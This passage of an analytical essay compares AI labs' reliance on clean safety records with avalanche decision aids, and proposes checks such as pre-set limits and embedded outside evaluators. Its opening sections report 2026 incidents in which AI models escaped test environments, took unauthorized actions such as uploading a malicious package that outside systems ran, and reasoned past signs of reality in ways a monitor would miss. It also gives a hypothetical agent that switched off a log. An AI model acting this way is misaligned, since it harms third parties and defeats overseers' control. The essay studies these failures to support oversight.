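Even the July search missed the January break-in by Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the earlier lack of reported incidents, although it relies on one of the company's own models to recognize misbehavior by others.

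Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they thought they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgment and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

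Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems ran it. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier models and described them in system cards. But it wrote that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us" that anything this severe was present. It had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

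The company's later tests gave mixed results. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 episode, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The classifiers on the public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. That is good news for ordinary users, but it also means that the public models' clean record was partly due to the classifiers and could not carry over to tests without them. One of the company's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

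Other organizations had trouble too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also lists Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped internal test environments that summer. Similar mistakes at several companies within months are more likely to come from an industry-wide habit than from one careless team.

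Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, thinks the habit extends beyond tests. Gioino reports that at a briefing in September, Chan said models inside labs often had not gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." He said this may have contributed to some of the incidents but did not name one. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. There is no comparable information from 2023 or 2024, so it is unclear whether labs had relaxed their internal safeguards or had never put them in place.

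### Pauses and calls to slow down

The labs reacted quickly once they learned of the incidents. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success at tasks, for several weeks. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to product work. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and in September it paused training again after another escape.

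These measures were partial. By the start of September, Anthropic had resumed most of the training, and neither company had stopped developing new models. Axios reported that before the incidents, Anthropic had argued that it had no immediate need to pause over its models' growing abilities as long as it followed its safety rules.

Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which both companies had endorsed. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI: "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events."

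In September, the heads of both companies called for slower progress, as NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face agents could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable and no better behaved. He acknowledged that the incident was easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he urged every lab to act as if it had happened to them. In the terms of near-miss research, he was asking them to treat it as a disaster that almost happened.

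On November 30, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, which it might extend in January. Accounts differ on what it delayed. CyberScoop describes a postponed release and limits on employees' use of the model, while *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training. The difference matters because a model that staff already use can do harm without being released. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had held back new models because its classifiers for catching misuse were not yet good enough.

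According to Nolan, Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, so this may be the proactive step Roon had asked for. Six weeks is a long time for a company that had recently announced two models only ten weeks apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try waiting only 14 days.

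Some of the lab employees closest to the models were not reassured. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) reported that the two companies were developing models too powerful to release safely, citing Axios interviews with at least 24 of their employees. Some of these employees said executives were out of touch with the size of the risk. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that holding back a model while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility starts in training. People who talk to reporters are not a random sample of a workforce, so these views may not be typical.

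### Complacency, competition or justified confidence

A lab may reduce a precaution because a clean safety record has made its staff too confident, because rivals are moving fast, or because it has good evidence that the danger is smaller. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| What to look at | Complacency | Competitive pressure | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the precaution fell | After a quiet period | After a rival's move | After new evidence of lower risk |
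| Which precautions fell | Cheap ones as well as costly ones | Mainly those that delay a release | Only those the evidence covers |
| What staff believed | The danger had passed | The danger remained | The danger was smaller, for stated reasons |
| What an incident revealed | Something nobody had thought to check | Something staff had already raised | Little that the lab had not predicted |

Competitive pressure is the best explanation for Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy. Justified confidence is a poor one, because the company said it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low. Anthropic did not cite years without a catastrophe as a reason to drop its promise, though a company is unlikely to admit to complacency, and competition is a more respectable reason to give. But concern about rivals appears throughout the policy as well as in the press statements, and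 Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

OpenAI's shorter tests are harder to explain. Competition would account for them, since testing delays a release, and better automation could justify some of the cut. Complacency could also have contributed, since managers under pressure to ship would find it easier to believe that a week was enough if the last few releases had gone well. These causes can act together, and the number of days spent testing isn't enough to tell them apart.

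The tests that were poorly isolated from the internet are the best evidence for complacency. Checking whether an exercise is connected to the internet is much less of a burden than delaying a model, so competition alone is a weak explanation for failing to do it, although hurried people skip easy checks too. The incidents also surprised the companies. Keeping precautions the same can also be complacent when models are becoming more dangerous.

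However, an ordinary mistake would look much the same. Two companies misunderstood each other about who had cut off the internet, which also happens in organizations that have never had a long quiet period. The incident reports do not describe anything that would show complacency instead, such as staff checking the connections for a time and then stopping, or someone proposing a check and being told that nothing had ever gone wrong.

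Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise, its public classifiers would have stopped the main incidents, and a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts found no other incidents as serious. On this evidence, a lab could reasonably relax somewhat about ordinary public use, but not about models it runs internally without those classifiers.

The reaction to the incidents is evidence against general complacency. Leaders who felt safe would not have paused training, moved hundreds of people and asked governments to slow their industry down. But the pauses came after the warnings, and the evidence from drug companies suggests that caution is strongest soon after an error. People can also worry sincerely about a catastrophe and still be careless about a specific way it could happen. Amodei had long written about these dangers, yet his company left the connection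 open.

The evidence about beliefs is especially thin. The November interviews suggest that staff may disagree, so a worried researcher and an overconfident executive can work at the same lab. Even an honest internal survey of risk estimates could miss complacency, as Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near misses suggest.

Outsiders also lack most of the records that would help them distinguish between the explanations, such as how many hours of testing each model received, which checks managers proposed to cut and why, and which proposals they turned down. Comparing the dates of policy changes with those of rivals' releases, as Barkett and colleagues suggest, requires less access, but releases are so frequent that it is hard to learn much from the dates. Much of the detailed evidence comes from what Anthropic has chosen to publish about itself. A lab that kept its policy history and incidents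 private would leave outsiders with less evidence of complacency, whether or not it was more careful.

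## Decision aids developed for avalanche terrain

Avalanche researchers could not measure skiers' complacency either, so many of them worked on skiers' decisions instead. Since the early 1990s they have developed decision aids, which are fixed rules, scores or checklists that settle or limit a choice made under risk. A skier who uses one at home should get the same answer whether they feel nervous or confident. Most of the aids use the public avalanche forecast, which rates the danger in a region as low, moderate, considerable, high or very high (called extreme in North America).

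An imaginary trip makes the aids easier to compare. Three friends want to ski a north-facing slope above the trees. The slope is 37 degrees at its steepest and bulges outward halfway down. The forecast danger is considerable, 40 centimeters of dry snow fell yesterday, and a slab avalanche came down on a nearby slope this morning.

### Munter's reduction method

The Swiss mountain guide Werner Munter caused an uproar in the early 1990s by arguing that skiers could judge a slope's risk in minutes, using simple multiplication and without digging into the snow. Munter (2001), in *Reduktionsmethode*, gives low danger a value of 2, moderate danger 4 and considerable danger 8, so the value doubles with each level. At high danger, skiers should simply stay on slopes under 30 degrees. At the lower levels, they divide the danger value by reduction factors, which are numbers that stand for precautions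 or favorable conditions:

residual risk = danger value / (factor × factor × factor), which must not exceed 1.

| Class | Precaution or condition | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| First | Steepest part is 35 to 39 degrees | 2 |
| First | Steepest part is about 35 degrees | 3 |
| First | Steepest part is 30 to 34 degrees | 4 |
| Second | Avoid slopes facing northwest through northeast | 2 |
| Second | Avoid the whole northern half | 3 |
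| Second | Avoid the directions and elevations named in the forecast | 4 |
| Second | People ski the slope constantly | 2 |
| Third | Large group, spaced out | 2 |
| Third | Group of two to four | 2 |
| Third | Group of two to four, spaced out | 3 |

A party can use one factor for steepness, one for the direction the slope faces and one for the group. When the avalanche danger is rated considerable, the party must use a steepness factor. The direction factors do not count in wet snow.

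The three friends get 2 for steepness and 2 for being a small group. Their residual risk is 8/(2 × 2) = 2, so they should not go. Keeping at least 10 meters apart on the way up, and more on the way down, lowers it to 8/(2 × 3) = 1.33, which is still too high. If they instead choose a neighboring slope of 33 degrees, the steepness factor rises to 4 and the residual risk is 8/(4 × 2) = 1, which is just acceptable.

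If people ski the 37-degree slope constantly, the friends gain another factor of 2. The calculated risk falls to 8/(2 × 2 × 2) = 1, so this slope is acceptable too. Heavy traffic therefore halves the calculated risk, as much as traveling in a small group does. Landrø and colleagues explain that skiing a slope during or right after every snowfall affects how the layers bond and how weak layers develop, so the heavily tracked part is more stable than the snow beside it. Frequent skiing does not help with very wet snow or with weak layers that persist deep in the snowpack.

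The credit depends on what skiers have done to the snow, so strangers and locals get the same amount. But Munter's list does not define "constantly," so a skier who badly wants to go could count a slope that was busy last week, before the storm.

Munter thought the best method was the one that best balanced risk against the trips people had to give up, not one that prevented every accident. By his estimate, skiers could avoid about 40 percent of avalanche deaths by giving up the riskiest 1 percent of planned tours. Keeping the residual risk at or below 1 would avoid more than 70 percent of deaths and leave about one death per 100,000 tours.

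### ALPTRUTh and the seven obvious clues

ALPTRUTh is a checklist of the seven danger signs that McCammon used for his exposure score. The capital letters stand for avalanches, loading, path, terrain trap, rating, unstable snow and thaw. The skier counts how many apply to the slope. The advice is normal caution for two or fewer, extra caution for three or four, and not skiing the slope for five or more.

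The three friends have four clues: the recent avalanche, the new snow, the danger rating and an obvious starting zone for avalanches. Under the checklist, they may go with extra caution. The neighboring 33-degree slope also has four clues, because the checklist does not include steepness.

Counting the clues takes no special skill, and six of the seven do not depend on the forecast. But the count measures only how closely a slope resembles places where people have had accidents. Accidents in McCammon's 2004 study had an average of 3.3 of the seven clues, so many of the parties involved would have been advised, at most, to use extra caution.

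### The Canadian Avaluator

Avalanches killed 29 people in western Canada in the winter of 2003, almost twice the usual number, and a government review recommended a simple decision aid for amateurs. Haegeli, McCammon and colleagues, in *The Avaluator*, describe the result, a pocket card that came out in 2006. (Some journals print Haegeli's name as Hägeli.)

One side of the card, used for trip planning, has a chart that combines the forecast danger with a rating of the terrain as simple, challenging or complex. More than thirty Canadian avalanche experts helped define its three zones. Trips in the green zone need normal caution, and trips in the yellow zone need extra caution and advanced skills. Trips in the red zone are not recommended without professional guidance. Canadian forecasts give separate danger ratings for high alpine terrain, the treeline and the forest below. In simple terrain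 a party uses the rating for its own elevation, but in harder terrain it must use the highest of the three, because an avalanche may start far above it.

The other side originally had the seven obvious clues. A second version in 2010 replaced them with a longer list that includes steepness. A skier adds one point for each of these conditions:

- a danger rating of considerable or higher
- a persistent weak layer
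- slab avalanches today or yesterday
- cracking or collapsing snow
- heavy new snow, wind or rain in the past two days
- rapid warming
- a terrain trap
- a convex or unsupported slope
- open ground or sparse trees

A slope of 30 to 35 degrees adds one point, and a steeper one adds two. A total above six means "not recommended." The friends score seven points on the 37-degree slope and six on the gentler one.

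| | 37-degree slope | 33-degree slope |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction method | Residual risk 2: do not go | Residual risk 1: acceptable |
| ALPTRUTh | 4 clues: extra caution | 4 clues: extra caution |
| Avaluator, second version | 7 points: not recommended | 6 points: extra caution |

Haegeli and colleagues left the final decision to the user, partly because they expected people who like risk to reject a card with a fixed limit. They may have been right, but a user who can choose the limit can also raise it after a few good seasons. They also warned that the card could not predict whether a slope would slide. A Canadian forecast can cover up to 30,000 square kilometers, and the regional rating matched local conditions only about 60 percent of the time.

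### Run lists for helicopter and snowcat guides

Helicopter and snowcat companies carry paying guests to remote slopes, and their guides have to choose terrain quickly all day. In Canada, the guides meet each morning before going out to assess the avalanche danger and go through a list of the company's runs. They mark each run green (open), yellow (open if a stated condition is met), red (closed) or black (not considered). During the day they choose from the open runs and pick a line down each one they ski, and they can change their plans if conditions get worse.

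According to *Development of operational decision support tools for mechanized ski guiding* (Sykes, Haegeli and colleagues, 2025), run lists let the guiding team agree on the day's terrain while emotions and time pressure are weaker than they will be on the mountain. The industry's association treats run lists as standard practice. Mechanized guided skiing has about one avalanche death per 100,000 skier days, though nobody can say how much the lists affect that rate.

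Sykes and colleagues tried to model how guides at one lodge in British Columbia made these choices. They had seven winters of run lists for 192 runs, and records of weather, avalanche danger, terrain and flight distance. One model was a diagram of causes and effects that they drew up with an experienced guide. The other two were machine-learning models that learned patterns from the data. The better of these two matched the guides' decision for 93.3 percent of about 20,900 run codes held back for testing. The diagram matched 84.6 percent on a somewhat larger test set.

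These figures are less impressive than they look, because a run's code stayed the same from one day to the next about 90 percent of the time. Copying the previous day's list would have beaten the diagram and come within a few points of the best model. Predicting when guides will change a run's code is harder. The best model identified 72 percent of the closings and 57 percent of the openings.

These models were trained on the guides' past decisions, so they reproduce the guides' habits, including any bad ones. The run codes don't show whether a closed slope would have slid or an open one nearly did. Sykes and colleagues acknowledge that the records may contain errors, biases and "potentially undesirable practices." Suppose the guides had gradually started opening one run in worse and worse conditions because nothing had ever happened there. In a model trained on those winters, this would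 be normal practice, and the model might flag a cautious guide's decision to close the run.

The previous day's code was also the strongest predictor of a given day's code, so the models tend to leave codes unchanged. Sykes and colleagues suggest showing guides the predictions after their meeting, since a team that sees them first may not discuss the runs properly. This would protect the discussion but would not remove old habits from the data.

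### How many accidents the aids would have prevented

Researchers usually test an aid by applying it to past accidents and calculating its prevention value, the share of parties that would not have gone if they had followed it. An early comparison, *Comparing Avalanche Decision Frameworks Using Accident Data from the United States* (McCammon and Hägeli, 2004), found that most aids did poorly when the danger was low or moderate, as it was in about 20 percent of accidents.

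McCammon and Hägeli (2007), in *An evaluation of rule-based decision tools for travel in avalanche terrain*, then applied five aids to 751 American accidents. The aids would have prevented 60 to 92 percent of them, whatever the party's level of training. But an aid can prevent accidents by ruling out nearly every slope, so McCammon and Hägeli also compared mobility, meaning how much terrain each aid leaves open, which they judged from slope angles. The checklist of obvious clues and the NivoTest, a Swiss list of 25 questions, allowed more travel in forest beside dangerous slopes. In a simulation of many imaginary users, the obvious clues checklist, which McCammon had devised himself, most often gave the best balance of prevention, mobility and ease of use.

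Uttl, McDouall and Mitchell disputed these results in *Evaluating the Avaluator Avalanche Accident Prevention Card 2.0* (2012). They re-examined a claim on the first Avaluator card that people who stayed off slopes with five or more clues would have avoided 77 percent of past accidents. The figure came from only 252 accidents, because Haegeli and McCammon had dropped every record that did not mention all seven clues. Witnesses usually report cracking snow if they notice it but seldom report that there was none, so a blank often means the clue was absent. When Uttl's group counted blanks as absent clues in similar American records, the figure fell to 18 percent.

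McCammon's earlier average also shows that 77 percent was too high for accidents in general. If 77 percent of accidents had at least five signs, the average would be at least 3.85, and his was 3.3. But 18 percent is probably too low, since some blanks must be clues that were present but that nobody wrote down. Gauthier found that the figure for Canadian accidents could be anywhere from 21 to 80 percent, depending on how one treats the blanks. The Canadian Avalanche Centre told its instructors to have students disregard the prevention values, and the second version of the card omitted those values.

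In the companion paper *Avalanche Accident Risk Reduction Tools in a North American Context*, Uttl, McDouall and colleagues applied several aids to more than 1,000 accidents. The second Avaluator would have prevented 17 to 35 percent of them and the NivoTest 17 percent. A simplified version of Munter's method for beginners would have prevented 75 percent, but it would also have kept people off avalanche terrain for most of a Canadian winter. The aids often gave different advice about the same accident, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.44 between the go or no-go advice of aids from different makers.

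Uttl's group had also proposed a deliberately absurd aid, in which the skier tosses seven coins and stays home if more than four land heads. This happens 23 percent of the time, so the coins would have "prevented" 23 percent of past accidents, about as many as the obvious clues did by the group's count. They would also have canceled 23 percent of the trips that ended safely. A useful aid has to stop a larger share of the dangerous trips than of the safe ones, and accident records cannot show whether it does.

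### From paper to the mountain

Even a correct prevention value can overstate the share of lives an aid would save, because it is calculated as if every party used the aid, obeyed it and then did nothing else dangerous. As an invented example, suppose an aid would have stopped 80 percent of fatal trips. If a quarter of parties use it, and half of those turn back when it tells them to, it stops 10 percent. If the parties that turn back go to other slopes with a quarter of the risk, the reduction falls to 7.5 percent. People might also take more risks on slopes that the aid allows.

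Use of the aids seems to be low. Landrø and colleagues cite a study in the Alps that found limited use among the amateurs they were meant for, and a later one in which none of the groups interviewed formally used a published aid. Uttl and colleagues note that avalanche accidents in Canada increased after the Avaluator came out, but more people were also going into the backcountry, so this does not show that the card failed.

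Teaching skiers about psychological traps, the usual alternative, may work no better. In *Beyond better decision making*, McCammon (2025) calls the data on such teaching inconclusive and notes that some indirect evidence suggests it is counterproductive.

### Adding the trips that ended safely

In *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk*, Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues (2021) partly supplied the missing count of safe trips. They compared 784 Swiss accidents with GPS tracks from more than 7,000 ski tours over 14 winters. This let them divide the number of accidents by the amount of travel for each kind of terrain and each danger level.

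Risk rose about fourfold from low to moderate danger and again from moderate to considerable, whereas Munter had assumed it doubled each time. If moderate danger keeps its value of 4, considerable danger should be 16. The friends' 33-degree slope, which was just acceptable before, would then have a residual risk of 2. This correction is rough, since better data would change the reduction factors too.

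Munter's method was also slightly too strict in how little credit it gives for avoiding the directions and elevations named in the forecast. It gives a reduction factor of 4, but Winkler and colleagues found nearly six times as much risk inside those areas as outside them. North-facing slopes were only about twice as risky as south-facing ones, according to the summary of the study in *Avalanche risk recalculated* (Accola, 2022). North-facing slopes have far more accidents, but more people ski them.

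The fourfold increase may understate how much more dangerous the snow becomes, because Winkler and colleagues measured the risk skiers actually took after reading the forecast and looking at the conditions. Some had presumably chosen gentler slopes on bad days. Volunteers supplied the tracks, mostly through mountaineering websites, and these cover only part of Swiss ski touring. They can therefore be used to compare risk between situations, but not to estimate how high it is on any given tour.

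### What experts use

Landrø and colleagues also asked the 100 experts in their survey about ten widely taught aids. Most knew several, but few used them in teaching, guiding or their own skiing.

| Aid | Experts who knew it | Experts who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction method | 68 | 9 |
| Avaluator, second version | 61 | 10 |
| ALPTRUTh | 27 | 3 |
| Systematic snow-cover diagnosis | 44 | 34 |

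The one popular aid in this table is very different from the rest. Its users dig into the snow, find the most important weak layer, test it and work out where else it is likely to be. Sixty experts also said they relied on intuition. The most common objection to the aids, raised by 29 percent, was that they oversimplified or did not fit the way experts decide. Another 24 percent found them too limiting, and 18 percent said they stopped people from thinking for themselves.

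On average, the experts said they considered 38 of the 53 factors on the researchers' list, compared with 11 in ALPTRUTh and 15 in the reduction method. Only 18 of the experts combined danger level with steepness, the basis of Munter's method. Just over half considered whether a route was unusual or seldom traveled, and few thought this decisive.

The survey does not show that weighing 38 factors is safer than counting seven. The experts were working from a list, and they may have ticked factors that rarely change their decisions on a slope. Only 16 of them had never been in a party where an avalanche caught someone. Those who had been in such accidents or incidents considered much the same factors as those who had not.

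Thirty-nine percent of the experts said they used a rule of thumb in familiar situations and careful analysis in unfamiliar ones. This answer is more worrying because McCammon's findings about familiar slopes suggest that experts should not be less careful there. Helicopter guides are experts too, and they work within limits set in advance. Professionals may accept such limits more readily when they draw them up together and their employer makes them part of the working day.

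### Credit for past success

The three friends would get the same scores even if they had skied the 37-degree slope safely every winter for ten years. Munter's method, ALPTRUTh and the Avaluator all rely on a few things a skier can see or read in a forecast, and none of them takes the party's record into account. The recommended limits are also set before anyone reaches the slope, so a skier who ignores them will at least notice doing so.

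Some aids give a little credit for other people's tracks. Switzerland's White Risk card lists frequent skiing as a factor in judging a slope, and its 2024 version advises staying in the part that already has tracks. The NivoTest adds one point if a route is seldom used, and a slope counts as hazardous above 22 points. This credit makes sense because repeated skiing can strengthen the snow. Using an AI model safely does not strengthen its successor in the same way, although developers may find and fix faults as people use the model.

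The Avaluator and the SnowCard, a German aid, allow more freedom to people with skills that beginners lack, whatever happened on their earlier trips. The Avaluator's yellow zone is for people with advanced training, and the SnowCard lets experienced users adjust the danger level after checking more factors on the spot.

One drawback of fixed limits is that they also exclude real local knowledge. Someone who has watched a slope for twenty winters may know exactly where it slides and after which storms. Under the reduction method, that person has to turn back at the same score as a visitor who arrived that morning, even on days when the slope would have held.

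## Checks a lab could use before relying on its record

In his 2015 essay *Heuristic Traps for Systems Operators*, the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker applied McCammon's avalanche research to people who run large computer systems. In his experience, operators think less about the safety of procedures they know well. He accepted that they would get nothing done if they examined every step. He thought a colleague's success with a procedure was evidence that it was safe, but that people gave such evidence too much weight. He recommended re-examining familiar procedures from time to time, especially when conditions change.

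Brooker had no data on how well this works and did not say how often operators should look again or what to look for. An AI lab could turn his advice into six routines. Nobody has tested the whole set at a lab, so the evidence comes from other fields and from partial versions that labs already use.

| Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| State what a dangerous model's record would have looked like | Counting quiet periods that could not have revealed the danger |
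| Fix limits before test results arrive | Moving a limit once the lab knows the result |
| Score visible warning signs | Letting past success outweigh signs that anyone can see |
| Give outsiders access and the right to publish | Relying only on people who share the lab's assumptions and deadlines |
| Measure inspectors with seeded tests | Mistaking poor attention for an absence of problems |
| Log near misses as failures | Treating lucky escapes as proof of safety |

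### Describing the record a dangerous model would leave

Suppose a lab wants to use a year without a detected incident as evidence that its current model does not sabotage users' code. Its staff first have to estimate how likely they would have been to detect sabotage if the model were prone to it. They think such a model would have had an 80 percent chance of sabotaging something during the year, and that reviewers would have had a 25 percent chance of noticing. The chance of a detected incident would therefore have been only 20 percent, so a dangerous model would still have had an 80 percent chance of leaving a clean record.

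If the lab began with a 50 percent estimate that the model was dangerous, and a safe model always leaves a clean record, the quiet year should lower that estimate to 44 percent. A second quiet year under the same monitoring would lower it to 39 percent. Better monitoring would lower it more than another year of waiting. If reviewers had a 95 percent chance of noticing sabotage, a single quiet year would lower the estimate from 50 percent to 19 percent.

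Before applying the result to a stronger model, the lab also has to state whether the older model was able to cause the harm in question. As in the example with ability and tendency, a model with very little ability will usually leave a clean record whatever its tendencies.

Barkett and colleagues make a stricter recommendation, that labs treat earlier deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and produce new evidence of safety, independent of that history, for each more capable generation. This is a good default when a lab cannot estimate what a dangerous model's record would have looked like. It seems too strict when two models are nearly identical and people use them in the same way, because the older model's record is then useful evidence about the newer one.

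They also recommend a pre-mortem, in which people imagine before a release that it has failed and work out which decisions led to the failure. This could give a lab the list of incidents it should have been looking for.

The percentages are partly guesses, so someone who wants to release a model can guess that reviewers notice nearly everything. After a quiet year, people can also persuade themselves that any danger would have been obvious. A lab can limit this by writing down its predictions before deployment, but few labs do anything so definite. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that others could clearly confirm or refute.

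### Setting limits before the results are in

NASA found cracks in the space shuttle's turbine blades at 1,375 seconds of operation, then made 1,375 seconds the limit. To avoid setting limits to fit its results, a lab could write down before testing which result triggers which safeguard, and give a dated copy to an outside evaluator. The lab could tighten a limit at any time but loosen it only for the next model. Heli-ski guides similarly agree on which runs they may ski before leaving for the mountain.

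Medicine has some evidence that advance commitments matter. Since 2000, researchers running large trials for the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute have had to declare in advance which outcome they will judge a treatment by. Kaplan and Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), found that 17 of 30 trials published before then showed a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 afterwards. Other things may also have changed, but one would expect this drop if researchers had previously been choosing the most flattering outcome.

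Setting a threshold in advance helps little if the measurement is vague. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the best estimate of the speedup just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

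METR later made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving on a set of benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A lab with a limit of 2 would be under it using the best estimate but over it using the top of the interval, so the lab should decide which figure its rule uses before the result is known.

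A lab can also set limits that it already expects the model to meet, or rewrite a rule when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. A dated copy of the rules held outside the lab cannot prevent this, but it lets outsiders see what changed and when.

### Scoring an invented release

The avalanche checklist ALPTRUTh assesses a slope by seven yes-or-no signs. A lab could use a similar checklist for a release. For example, a hypothetical lab wants to launch a new coding agent after twelve uneventful releases.

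| Sign | What the lab knows | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New dangerous ability | The model finds exploitable software flaws that the last one missed | Yes |
| Wider access | Customers will be able to run it unattended on their servers | Yes |
| Recent unexplained behavior | It switched off a log twice during staff use, and nobody knows why | Yes |
| Shortened testing | Testers had ten days, as they did last time | No |
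| Signs of test recognition | Its written reasoning sometimes mentions that it may be in a test | Yes |
| Changed safeguards | The classifiers are the same as before | No |
| Deadline pressure | The company has announced a launch date | Yes |

The release scores five, and the twelve uneventful releases don't affect the score. Suppose the lab's rule is an ordinary review for a score of up to two, approval by someone outside the product team for three or four, and no release at five or more. The lab has to wait, but it can lower the score to four by keeping the old limits on access, and to three by also finding out why the model switched off the log.

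The list, the equal weights and the thresholds are illustrative. Nobody has calibrated them, so a score of five does not correspond to any particular probability of harm. A new dangerous ability may well matter more than a launch date, and a single sign could be serious enough by itself to justify stopping a release.

Some answers are also debatable. For example, the lab has not cut its ten days of testing, but ten days may be too few for a stronger agent. The lab should therefore write down what counts as a yes, and count an unanswered question as a yes. The Avaluator's early figures were misleading partly because it was unclear what a blank in an accident record meant.

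There are too few incidents from 2026 to improve the score by fitting it to them, and nobody has a matching list of releases and tests that went well. Suppose four incidents all involved wider access than before. If nine out of ten uneventful cases did too, there would be a 66 percent chance of seeing it in all four incidents even if wider access had no bearing on them. Investigators would also look harder for deadline pressure after an incident than after a quiet release, so even the comparison of yes and no answers would be unreliable.

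Most of the known incidents also happened in badly isolated cybersecurity tests. A score fitted to them might work quite well for identifying another badly isolated test but be useless for judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

The evidence for scoring is modest. Researchers disagree widely about how many avalanche accidents such lists would have prevented, and few experts use them. But scoring at least requires someone to answer every question, and it shows the lab's reasons if managers decide to go ahead anyway.

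### Letting outsiders look and publish

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on monitoring and procedures that a tester cannot examine through the model alone. The argument is sound, though Apollo stands to gain from wider access.

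In early 2026, METR tried a review that was not tied to any release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Outside review can also lead a lab to revise its arguments. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, and the second took account of changes METR expected the company to make.

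Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access," with the aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information but cannot veto its conclusions.

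The first big result came on November 5, when METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know they are relying on its judgment, though they still cannot check it.

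Bot Mutiny describes other limits on METR's independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

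OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavorable.

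*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another restriction in Apollo's agreement. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. The restriction could keep errors and gossip out of a report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can reveal.

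Transluce will have six weeks to assess OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Unreleased models were involved in OpenAI's 2026 incidents, so if Transluce found a similar problem in an internal model, it could report it to the committee but could not publish it.

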